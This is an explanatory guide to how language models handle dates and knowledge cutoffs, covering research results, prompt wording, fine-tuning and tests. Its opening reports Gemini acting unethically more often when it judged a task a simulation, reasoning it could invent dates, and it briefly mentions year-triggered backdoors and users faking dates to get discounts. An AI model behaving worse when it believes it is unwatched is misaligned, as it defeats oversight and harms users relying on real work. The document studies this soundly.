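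The results suggest why the problem could matter beyond dates. Gemini took unethical actions more often when its reasoning described a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it described a trap or a safety test. In one simulated task, it reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". If a correct date leads a model to treat real work as a simulation, the model might act the same way. The team didn't test this and doesn't claim that the model's interpretation caused its actions.

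Models may also reject a correct date as a side effect of being trained to resist manipulation. Users sometimes try to get around a model's rules by making false claims about its situation, so developers have a reason to make models wary of such claims. Gemini's accusations against Karpathy fit this explanation. The April 2025 case fits it less well, because the model's reasoning listed a typo as the most likely explanation and a test as only a possibility. Wariness of users also can't easily explain why Gemini 3 doubted a date that the developer supplied in the system prompt.

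Finally, the news itself may be hard to believe. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged news videos from their content alone. It labelled a real construction accident as fake because the injury, an impalement on a steel bar, seemed "highly improbable". Another model in the study could look for evidence, but it treated finding none as proof that the event hadn't happened. A model that searches in the first hours after an event could make the same mistake.

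Improbable news probably makes models more likely to reject a date, but Gemini 2.5 rejected one that came with no news. In the video study, the first model also made a calendar error that news coverage wouldn't have corrected. It treated 29 February 2024 as a date that didn't exist, although 2024 was a leap year.

### When models follow a source over stored knowledge

In controlled experiments, recent models usually accept a document that contradicts their stored knowledge, though older results were mixed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and the models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models newly written passages that supported a different answer, and the models adopted that answer about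 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how internally consistent the passages were. If someone changes only the name in a biography, the other details still describe the original person, and this mismatch can lead the model to reject the new name. A fluent passage written around the new answer has no such mismatch. By the same logic, a complete news article should be more convincing than an old page with a new date on it.

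Jeripity Venkata's experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each was paired with a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer. In one version, the model received this sentence with the question. In another, it answered first and was then told that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer. For Llama 4 Maverick, it groups the results by how many people read about the subject on Wikipedia.

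| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, least-read subjects | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, most-read subjects | 72.0% | 53.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the wrong answer 97.6% of the time when the sentence accompanied the question. This is evidence that Gemini models don't generally resist users' claims, although a film's director is much less contentious than the current year.

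The drop in the last column may help explain why arguing with a model about the date is so frustrating. Once the model has written that the year is 2024, that answer weighs against later evidence. Well-known facts were also harder to override, and the model's default year probably appeared many thousands of times in its training data. However, the experiment tested false statements about mostly stable facts, so the percentages may differ for true news.

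Facts that change over time can be harder to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment by Marjanović and colleagues in which a contradicting passage was less likely to change the model's answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change. This is a problem for users because regularly changing facts most often need correcting.

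Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But for films and books, many of these edits are probably routine maintenance rather than changes in the facts, so the two results can both be right.

Sometimes two facts stored in the model conflict, as with Vietnam's 2025 reform. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models on cases selected because the model was known to have learned the newer fact but gave the older one by default. With a date at the start of the prompt, the models gave the newer fact in 61 to 81% of these cases. The paper's method for detecting such conflicts in advance worked hardly better than chance, so a developer can't easily tell which answers a date will improve.

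### How the expected delay affects belief in a date

Two models could draw opposite conclusions from the same date, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 19 in 20 conversations are real and have a correct date, while 1 in 20 is staged and has a false one. Before a model reads the date, the odds that the conversation is real are 19 to 1.

The prompt gives a date 18 months after the model's cutoff. Assume that 2% of staged conversations use a date in that month. The model also needs an estimate of how many real conversations take place then. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

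odds that the date is true = 19 × (share of real conversations in that month ÷ share of staged conversations with that date)

A model that expects people to use it for a couple of years might estimate that 5% of its real conversations take place in that month. The odds that the date is true are then 19 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 47.5 to 1, a probability of 98%. A model that expects people to use it around its cutoff might estimate 0.1%. The odds then fall to 19 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.95 to 1, a probability of 49%.

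Both models use the same estimate of how common staged conversations are. The second assigns a much higher probability to the conversation being staged only because it assigns a low probability to being used so late. The next table also varies the share of real conversations.

| Real conversations | Model expects use 18 months after its cutoff | Model expects use around its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
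| 19 in 20 | 98% | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 12% | 0.3% |

The middle row could represent a model that training has made too quick to suspect it is being tested. Even for such a model, expecting late use makes a large difference.

The example also suggests why Karpathy's evidence failed. Suppose the second model reads a news article from the supplied month that is five times as likely to appear in a real conversation as in a staged one. The probability that the date is true rises from 49% to 83%, and a second independent article raises it to 96%. But someone staging a conversation might well add matching articles. If the articles are equally likely in real and staged conversations, the probability stays at 49% however many the user pastes in. Results from the model's own search tool are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control them.

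The example shows only that a reader with a mistaken idea of the usual delay could reasonably doubt a correct date. Language models don't necessarily make calculations like this, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reach an answer.

### Some supplied dates are false

Models are sometimes right to doubt a supplied date. Van Adrichem and colleagues and Eliseev and Seleznev all deliberately gave models false dates. For a model in a research laboratory, the bottom row of the table may be closer to the truth than the top one. Ordinary applications also supply wrong dates, for example when a developer leaves last year's date reminder in the prompt.

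Users may also have a reason to lie about the date. A customer could tell a shop's assistant that it is still March to get a discount that expired in April. An attacker can also train a model to behave normally until its prompt contains a particular year. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention this as one way a model's flawed idea of the current time could cause harm.

A model can be right to doubt news for similar reasons. The study of news videos includes a clip claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. The model reasoned that such an event would be major news, found no credible reports and correctly labelled the clip as fake. Training should not remove this kind of checking. In Karpathy's case, the model went wrong by giving a confident verdict when it had no means of checking.

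A reasonable policy is for the model to use the date in the system prompt as its working date and mention a conflict only if it affects the answer. If a user gives a different date, the model can ask about it or check with a tool. The application should enforce expiry dates, discounts and permissions using its own clock, so that a false date in the conversation can't change them.

### What reduces rejection

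The probability example suggests telling the model what delay to expect. The system prompt template already states that today's date is correct even though it is later than the cutoff. A developer whose model still doubts the date could add something like this:

```
Today is {number} months after your knowledge cutoff. This is normal
because people use a model for months or years after its training data ends.
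```

You will see events, products and office holders that you do not
recognize. Some will be surprising. This alone does not mean that
they are fictional or that this is a test.
```

The application should calculate the number of months. No published experiment seems to test whether this kind of wording, or the similar wording in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, reduces rejection.

There is more evidence that independent, dated sources help. Search ended the refusal in Karpathy's case, and ChatGPT answered the Maduro question correctly after searching. Using more sources may also help. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models gave their memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time when given 50 to 100 passages. Establishing the date doesn't require that many, but a few reports from different publishers should be more convincing than one.

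Search doesn't always fix the problem. Gemini 3 sometimes treated its own search results as simulated, but its answers in those cases were still mostly correct. Search may therefore correct a model's answer even if its reasoning still treats the results as simulated.

The application should probably also supply the date and sources before the model answers, because models were less willing to change an answer they had already given. If a model has already denied the date, a user may do better to start a new conversation with the sources in the first message than to keep arguing. This advice is extrapolated from Jeripity Venkata's results on mostly stable facts.

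The system prompt is probably still the better place for the date, but no one seems to have directly compared giving the same date in a system prompt and in a user's message. In the Gemini 3 cases, the model's responses expressed doubt about dates given in the system prompt, so putting the date there isn't always enough.

Telling the model which source to use when its memory conflicts with a document may help. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when the prompt told them to rely only on it. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, this fell to between 6 and 71%, depending on the model. An instruction such as "For anything after your cutoff, rely on the search results and not on memory" is less strict than the one in the experiment, but it also tells the model which source to use. The developer should limit the instruction to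 search results or other trusted documents, because the experiment also shows how easily models accept a false statement.

Fine-tuning with a dated system prompt made the smaller OLMo2 model more likely to use a supplied date. But even before this training, the model didn't produce arguments about the date as Gemini did, so the result doesn't show that the same training would stop a reasoning model from treating the date as part of a test.

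## Training models to state their cutoff and use their latest knowledge

A developer who can train a model as well as prompt it can teach it to state its own cutoff correctly, to use a date in the prompt, and to answer from the latest facts it has learned. These are separate goals, and a model can meet one and miss another. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021, yet it attempted about 94% of the questions in *LLMLagBench* on events between 2021 and September 2023.

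### Teaching a model its own cutoff

A model can't learn its cutoff from ordinary training text, because almost nobody writes about a model before it exists. Developers have the same problem with the model's name, and they solve it by writing questions and answers about the model and adding them to the fine-tuning data.

*Tulu 3 Datasets*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes OLMo, includes 24 of these "hard-coded" examples, covering questions such as "Who built you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?" The dataset repeats each one several times, presumably so that the much larger number of other examples doesn't outweigh them. None of them asks about the cutoff or the date.

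A later set of more than 50 examples, hardcoded-olmo-2, does include a question about the cutoff. The answer gives November 2024, as does the system prompt that accompanies the examples. Ai2 apparently prepared the set for OLMo 2, though it's unclear whether any released model was trained on it.

When the date is in both places, the model may learn to copy it from the prompt instead of storing it in its weights. The smaller OLMo2 model learned to do much the same with the current year when researchers fine-tuned it with a year in the system prompt. Copying works well if every application supplies the right cutoff, but a model that has only learned to copy must guess when the prompt has no cutoff line.

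The November 2024 date is also doubtful. Van Adrichem and colleagues list December 2023 as the end of OLMo2's main training data. The names of the two datasets end in "1124", so November 2024 may be when Ai2 assembled them. A developer who mistakes the assembly date for the end of the data will train a model to state a cutoff almost a year too late.

Hard-coded answers can also go out of date. The Tulu 3 examples describe OLMo as a model "expected in early 2024", and the OLMo 2 set keeps that line despite its later cutoff. In other answers, someone seems to have replaced only the name "Tülu" with "OLMo 2", leaving the claim that "OLMo 2" originally meant a breed of camel. An outdated cutoff can remain in the same way when a developer adds newer text to the training data but reuses last year's examples. It's safer to store the cutoff once, next to the description of the training data, and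 have a program insert it into every example.

Closed developers disclose less about this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't seem to have published the examples that teach a model its cutoff, if they use any.

### How accurately models state their cutoffs

Of the 23 models in *LLMLagBench* with a published cutoff, six gave the developer's date to the month and 17 gave an earlier date. Among those 17, the median gap was 13 months and the largest was 34 months, for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

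Four of the six correct models were Llama models, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The Llama models may have copied the answer from their prompt. Meta's standard prompt for Llama 3.1 includes a line with the cutoff, but it's unclear whether the test included that line.

Some of the wrong dates look like copies of OpenAI's cutoffs. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023, and five models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI gave the same month. One was Grok 4, whose measured knowledge runs to about the end of 2024. Several other models gave September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

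A model could pick up these dates from ChatGPT conversations in its training data, though any single match could also be a coincidence. Mammouth resells access to several models without adding the providers' system prompts. Its help page, *Model versions (FAQ)*, describes a similar confusion about names, in which DeepSeek's model told users it was OpenAI's GPT-4. To reduce the risk, developers can search their fine-tuning data for phrases such as "knowledge cutoff" and "as of my last update" and delete answers in which another model describes itself.

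The cutoff a model states can also change while its knowledge stays the same. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 had the same measured drops in accuracy, the last in July 2024. Version 3 stated its cutoff as December 2023, and version 3.1 stated November 2024. If the measurement is right, version 3 understated its cutoff by seven months and version 3.1 overstated it by four.

The stated cutoff also doesn't reliably predict when a model will decline to answer. Grok 4's stated cutoff was about a year too early, but its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around the point where its knowledge ended. gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of questions about events after its last measured drop, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who wants a model to be careful about recent events therefore has to train that behaviour too, with questions about particular events as well as about the cutoff.

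No controlled study of cutoff training seems to exist. The closest evidence is the year-shifted fine-tuning of OLMo2, which concerned the current year instead of the cutoff. A good study would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, add cutoff examples to only one, and then ask both about their cutoff in new wordings, with and without a system prompt. It would also check whether the copy trained on cutoff examples had started to withhold facts from just before the cutoff.

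Until someone runs such a study, a sensible set of examples would ask about the cutoff in dozens of ways, with no system prompt in many of the examples. The developer also has to decide which date to teach. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a published cutoff may cover only the main training data, while users' ratings of answers, collected later, can leak a little newer information. A few leaked facts don't make the model reliable for the months after the published cutoff, so the examples should give the reliable cutoff.

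### Training on prompts that contain a date

Training can also get a model used to seeing a date in its prompt. Llama 3 is the best-known open example. In version 3.1, Meta's standard system prompt begins with two lines:

```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: {date}
```

If the prompt gives both the current date and the cutoff date, the model can work out how old its knowledge is. The OLMo 2 examples have a cutoff line but no line giving the current date, so a model can't learn from them how the two dates relate.

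To teach this, a developer could put both lines at the top of many fine-tuning examples, vary the date, and write each answer to fit. The table gives some possibilities.

| Date in the prompt | Request | What the target answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| One month after the cutoff | Name the finance minister | Give the name, with a short warning if no search tool is available |
| Eighteen months after | Name the finance minister | Search, or give the name and explain that it is eighteen months old |
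| Eighteen months after | Count the days to a deadline | Calculate from the supplied date |
| Eighteen months after | Edit an article about an unfamiliar president | Edit it as real news |
| None | Give the current year | Explain that it can't check, and estimate |

The dates in the training examples should extend well past the cutoff, to the end of the period in which people will use the model. If all the examples have dates from the month of training, the model isn't trained on later dates, when most of the errors occur. It isn't clear how widely Meta varied the date when it trained Llama 3.

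The developer should also check that the answers are right for each date, because a model can react to a date without using it correctly. *Engram Injection* (2026) describes a system that receives the time as a separate numerical input, called a clock, instead of as text. Changing the clock changed how strongly the model favoured one answer over another. But in a separate test, the model's "clock-shift success" score, which apparently measures whether it switches to the answer that is valid at the new time, averaged zero across three training runs.

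### Set the Clock

A model asked who holds an office may name the previous holder even if it has also learned the name of the new one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, studied whether prompting or training could correct this without teaching the model new facts. Their goal was to get a model to answer from what it knows about one target year, which they called temporal alignment.

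They built a dataset of questions whose answers change often, called TAQA, from Wikipedia tables with a column for dates. They kept 17,932 tables with an entry for every year from 2010 to 2023 and had GPT-4 write questions from them. They then removed questions with fewer than five different answers since 2000, near-duplicates, and most questions with numerical or very common answers. This left 20,148 questions, which they split into 10,148 for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for testing, with no Wikipedia page contributing to more than one group. They checked 200 questions by hand and found 92.5% were correct.

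They scored answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 100 for a perfect match. The target-year F1 compares the model's answer with the correct answer for one year, such as 2022. A second score, the decayed F1, gives partial credit for older answers:

decayed F1 for year j = the highest value of (F1 for year i) × 0.8^|i − j|, over all years i from 2000 to 2023

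An answer that was fully correct three years before the target year gets 0.8³, or 51%, of the credit. The last score, the maximum F1, gives full credit for an answer that was correct in any of those years.

The maximum F1 matters because some wrong answers were never correct. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "stale recall", where a model names a former office holder, from "confabulation", where it names someone who never held the office. Temporal alignment can correct stale recall if the model has also learned the newer name. If alignment training increases confabulation, the maximum F1 should fall.

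Before any correction, LLaMA2-70B scored highest against the answers for 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022. Ordinary assistant training didn't help. Tülu2-70B, an assistant made from LLaMA2, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, compared with 17.2 for the original model.

Zhao and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was a prompt that added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and included five example questions with answers from 2022. They tried several random sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the development questions.

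Target-year fine-tuning trained the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no date in the prompt. The aim was to bring out facts the model had already learned, because training on unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to invent answers. To find suitable questions, the researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and chose the questions where the model came closest to the correct answer. On LLaMA2-13B, this selection scored 20.5, slightly better than 5,000 random questions (19.5) or the whole training set (19.8).

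Adaptive fine-tuning is for questions whose 2022 answer the model hasn't learned. For each question, the researchers started at 2022 and moved back a year at a time until one of ten sampled answers closely matched that year's correct answer. They then trained the model to name that year and give its answer, starting with words such as "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year ...".

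| LLaMA2-70B | F1 for 2022 | Decayed F1 for 2022 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with year and examples | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Prompting gained 10.2 points and fine-tuning 10.7, so for these questions most of the benefit was available without any training. Prompting fell further behind when the target was 2021, gaining 6.1 points compared with 9.4 for fine-tuning. The prompt also contained five well-chosen examples, so this comparison doesn't show that a date alone would do as well.

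Adaptive fine-tuning scored lower on the 2022 answers but gave the most answers that had been correct at some point. It may be the better choice for a reference tool that shows the year beside each answer, but target-year fine-tuning seems preferable for a tool that gives only the answer.

The researchers also checked whether the model was just memorizing facts from the training questions. The gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones, which suggests the model wasn't memorizing. Training on answers from random years didn't make the model's answers more recent, so practice with the question format can't explain the improvement. Answers about popular subjects improved most, probably because the model had learned more about those subjects.

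The model fine-tuned to 2019 scored higher on its 2019 answers than the model fine-tuned to 2022 did on its 2022 answers. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the training data contained too little about the last years before the cutoff. Alignment can only bring out what a model has already learned, which limits how much it can help with recent facts. The absolute scores are also low, partly because TAQA asks questions about obscure subjects, and the answers change almost every year.

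### Later results on temporal alignment

In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) repeated part of this work and tested another method, activation engineering, or steering. This method changes the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt, but not its weights. They ran a year such as "2022" through the model, recorded the numbers in some of its layers, and added a multiple of them when the model read a question. In the version that usually worked best, they also subtracted the numbers for the word "recent".

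The table gives F1 for the 2022 answers on all 9,000 test questions. The researchers fine-tuned the largest model with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 9.6 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Year in the prompt | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Steering | 12.3 | 12.9 | 19.1 |

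It's unclear why these scores are so much lower than those Zhao and colleagues reported. In this study, putting the year in the prompt raised the largest model's score by 3.0 points, compared with 4.7 for fine-tuning. The examples in these prompts didn't involve facts that change over time, so the well-chosen examples in the earlier study may partly explain why prompting worked better there.

The year alone helped much more on simple questions about heads of government. With 2020 as the target, it raised LLaMA2-70B's score from 43.4 to 68.3, and the best steering setting reached 69.4.

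Steering took 0.05 seconds to prepare, while fine-tuning took 10 to 30 minutes on one to three high-end graphics processors. But steering requires access to the model's internal computations, which commercial APIs normally don't provide. The researchers also chose which layers to steer partly by trying them on 1,000 of the test questions, which probably inflates the steering scores a little.

Govindan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made LLaMA2-13B overconfident, though they checked only one model and one year. On those 1,000 questions, the model answered "I don't know" 110 times without a year, 64 times with one, 94 times with steering, and only 3 times after fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a model to give its latest knowledge should therefore include questions it can't answer and reward it for answering "I don't know".

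The dates in a model's answers also need to be checked separately. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on current facts and found that, on questions from Wikipedia, their scores fell by an average of 21.7% when the date in the answer also had to be right. This matters for adaptive fine-tuning because a user could trust an answer more when it includes a year, even if the year is wrong.

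The tests in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* showed that newer models also respond to a date. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison between prompting and fine-tuning on a current large model, but *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) introduces a newer question set, ChronosAlign, with about 26,000 questions covering 2010 to 2025.

For most developers, this evidence favours trying a date in the prompt first, perhaps with a few examples of current answers. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the model has to work without a date, or when the developer wants it to name the year its information comes from.

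### Putting dates into the training text

Fine-tuning tries to sort out facts from different years after the model has learned them. Another approach is to label the text with dates while the model is learning them. In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues added timestamps to the text that a model learned to predict, according to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

A small example shows why this should help. Suppose 80% of the training text about an office names the former minister and 20% names the new one. Without dates, the best a model can do is to give the two names probabilities of 80% and 20%, so it will usually give the old one. If each text carries its year, and the office changed hands between two years, the model can learn to be almost certain of the right name for each year. The uncertainty about the name falls from 0.72 bits to zero:

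−0.8 × log₂(0.8) − 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = 0.72

*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) analyses this benefit mathematically. It also points out that sorting the training text from oldest to newest isn't equivalent to adding dates. Sorting doesn't change the average prediction error over the whole dataset for any given set of weights, but it can affect which weights training produces, because the model reads the newest text last.

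Training a model on dated text doesn't teach it which facts go with the dates it sees in everyday use, because those dates are later than any in the training text. The developer still has to teach the model to use its latest facts for such dates and to warn that those facts may be old. Dated training is also hard to apply to the many web pages that have no reliable date.

*TiMoE* (2025) trains six separate models, called experts, each on text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. To process a document from 2018, the system combines the predictions of only the experts whose periods had begun by then. This keeps out later knowledge, whereas telling a model in a prompt to ignore that knowledge works poorly.

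In the simplest version of TiMoE, every eligible expert has equal weight. That suits facts that don't change, but it could be a problem for a fact that changed last year, because five older experts might favour the old answer and only the newest might favour the new one. Another version trains a component called a router along with the expert for each document's period. A developer could presumably add an expert for each new period without changing the older ones, but then each expert learns from only a fraction of the text.

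### Updating a model with new data

None of the alignment methods gives a model facts from after its cutoff. To add such facts to the weights, the developer has to train the model on newer text, usually by continuing the original training.

*LLMLagBench* gives two reasons why developers rarely retrain a model on new data. Retraining a large model is expensive, and new data can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older text with the new, but this adds to the cost. That helps explain why a model usually keeps the same knowledge until its successor comes out.

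A partial update may also leave a model's knowledge of some subjects out of date. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text, which could explain the model's two drops in accuracy. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

The order of the original training text may affect how quickly a model learns updates. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, a small model with 110 million weights, apparently trained on text in chronological order, needed 53 training steps to replace an old fact with a new one. A model trained on text in random order needed 89. Adding a new fact took 38 steps in the first model and 57 in the second. A similar reduction would be useful in a large commercial model, but an experiment this small can't show whether it would occur there.

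Further training can also weaken what a model learned about its own limits. *LLMLagBench* compared Mistral Small 3.2 with PLLuM, a version that other developers trained further. The original refused nearly all questions about events in 2025 and answered the other 15 incorrectly. PLLuM tended to answer, but gave a fully correct answer to only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. The extra training may have removed the habit of refusing but not added the missing knowledge, though the two models probably differ in other ways too.

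After an update, the developer should repeat the fine-tuning on cutoff questions and recent events, with the new cutoff date in every example. The developer should also add the new date to the system prompt and documentation. Otherwise, users may see a mismatch like the one users reported for GPT-5.4.

For facts that change every month, such as prices, retrieval takes far fewer resources than updating the model's weights. Updating the weights makes more sense for knowledge that affects many answers, such as the changes in a new version of a programming language.

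### Estimating the date when the prompt has none

Some applications will always omit the date, so it's worth training a model to guess it well. By default, a model usually guesses the last year that appears often in its fine-tuning data. A better guess allows for the time between the cutoff and when the model is used.

Suppose a model's knowledge ends in June 2026. Its developer releases it at the end of October 2026, and people use it at a steady rate until the end of February 2028. These dates are invented, but a four-month gap before release is typical of recent models. The model is then in use for 16 months:

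| Year | Months in use | Probability that a request comes from this year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2027 | 12 | 75% |
| 2028 | 2 | 12.5% |

The best single guess is 2027, even though the model has read almost nothing about that year.

A developer could train this by taking prompts without a date and giving each one a hidden date drawn from the expected period of use. Training would reward the model for the probability it gave to the right year. With a suitable score, such as the Brier score, the model does best on average by learning the probabilities in the table. Training the model to answer "2027" every time, a method suggested by the year-shifted fine-tuning of OLMo2, would be simpler, but the answer would express no doubt and would be wrong from January 2028.

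The model should also use any clues to the date in the conversation. If the user pastes an error log from 3 April 2027, the current year can't be 2026 unless the log has the wrong date or the data is artificial. Of the months from April 2027 to February 2028, nine are in 2027 and two are in 2028, so the probability of 2027 rises to 82%. The probability should be even higher because people usually paste logs soon after an error.

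*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) uses a document's text to predict when it was written. Several retrieval models, each specialized in a different period, convert the document into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier predicts the date from the combined lists. This worked better than a single model trained on all the periods. The same method could help label undated training text, but it can only choose among periods it has already seen, so it would assign a conversation from 2027 to an earlier period, which is the error the developer is trying to fix. Explicit dates and unfamiliar product versions are probably better clues that a text was written after the cutoff.

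In a good target answer to "What year is it?", the model would explain that it has no clock and then give its estimate, such as "It is probably 2027." For a task that needs an exact date, such as calculating a deadline, the model should check a clock tool or ask the user. The training data should also include prompts that supply a date, so that the model learns to use that date instead of its estimate.

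No published study seems to have trained a model to estimate the date in this way. Such training, if it worked, might also make the model less likely to reject a correct date, because a date in 2027 would match the model's own estimate.

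## Testing a system for date and cutoff errors

This test checks whether adding a date, a search tool or extra training worked. Most of it needs only the system's answers, so a company can run that part on an assistant built on someone else's model. The first step is to find the model's effective cutoff, because a question about an event from March tests how a system handles unfamiliar news only if the model hasn't learned about the event.

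### Finding the text a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p over all N tokens) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity. Since Wikipedia pages keep changing, the researchers could look for the month whose versions a model predicts best:

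1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited pages and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the averages from 0 to 1 so that they could compare models.
5. They took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

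For three early open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the lowest month was March 2020, the same month as the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's lowest month was in mid-2019.

Researchers searched RedPajama's data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages whose new releases contain many old pages. The programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in a citation number or spacing. FalconRW's developers left out Wikipedia's own site, but their model still matched versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 because other sites had copied them.

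The training data for the three early models included the same copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without these repeats had an earlier and less distinct effective cutoff, so repeating up-to-date text seems to be one way developers can move the effective cutoff later.

This method has become a poor guide to where a model's training data ends. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to five OLMo2 and Llama 3 models, the estimates fell three to five years before the end of the data, while the year implied by tense came much closer. Some of that gap may be real, since a model can be trained on text from 2023 and still know Wikipedia mostly from older copies. The method also needs the model's probability for every token of a supplied text, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

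### Finding where answers about the news get worse

*LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers. Its developers built and used it as follows:

1. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 8,400 questions from them. People then kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. This left about seven questions a week.
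3. Each tested model answered every question, with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it didn't know.
4. DeepSeek-V3 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 1 or 2.
5. A program put the scores in date order and looked for dates where the average changed abruptly. Every extra break makes the averages fit the scores better, so the program applies a penalty for each one and keeps only breaks that improve the fit by more than the penalty.

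For the 23 models with a published cutoff, the last drop came before the developer's date in 17 cases, in the same month in three and later in three. The median drop was three months early, and the earliest was 17 months early. The drop can also come earlier in a smaller model, probably because it retains less of its training data. Llama 3.1 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but the drop came in September 2023 for the version with 70 billion weights and in March 2023 for the one with 8 billion.

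The benchmark's public leaderboard also gives monthly averages, which are more informative than a single date. The table shows three newer models.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Measured drops | June 2024 | Sept 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 | 1.79 | 1.83 | 0.63 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
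| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.21 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends abruptly, close to its stated cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge fades over several months and is already poor in the month of its stated cutoff. Each monthly figure comes from only about 30 questions, so small differences between months mean little.

The early drops need more caution. At least eleven models from nine developers had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their data collection in the same week, so the questions from after that date may be harder. The leaderboard scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which has substantial knowledge of 2024, give some support for this explanation. They fell from 1.71 in February 2023 to 1.11 in March and rose to 1.43 in April. This weakens the suggestion that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop,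 in the same month, came from Anthropic training it in two stages. A tester can detect hard months by giving the same questions to a model with a much later cutoff. If both models do badly on the same month, the questions are probably the cause.

A drop can also come from trained caution, since a model may refuse to answer questions about months covered in its training data. GPT-4o refused 99% of questions about events after its drop. A multiple-choice version of the test, with no option to decline, helps to separate lack of knowledge from refusal.

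A company can build a smaller version from news in its own field, with perhaps 20 questions for each month from a year before the stated cutoff to six months after it. The margin of error for each month's accuracy would be nearly 20 percentage points, but a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% would still be obvious.

### Six sets of questions

The main test has one set of questions for each of the four kinds of error, plus two sets of controls. In these examples, the effective cutoff is January 2026, the test takes place on 1 October 2026, and a new finance minister took office on 1 September.

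| Set | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "today" | An invoice was due on 15 September. Is it late? | Yes, by 16 days |
| Outdated fact | Draft a letter to the finance minister | A letter to the new minister |
| Denied event | Summarize reactions to the new minister's appointment | A summary from search, or a statement that it can't confirm the appointment |
| Misstated cutoff | How recent is your knowledge? | About January 2026 |
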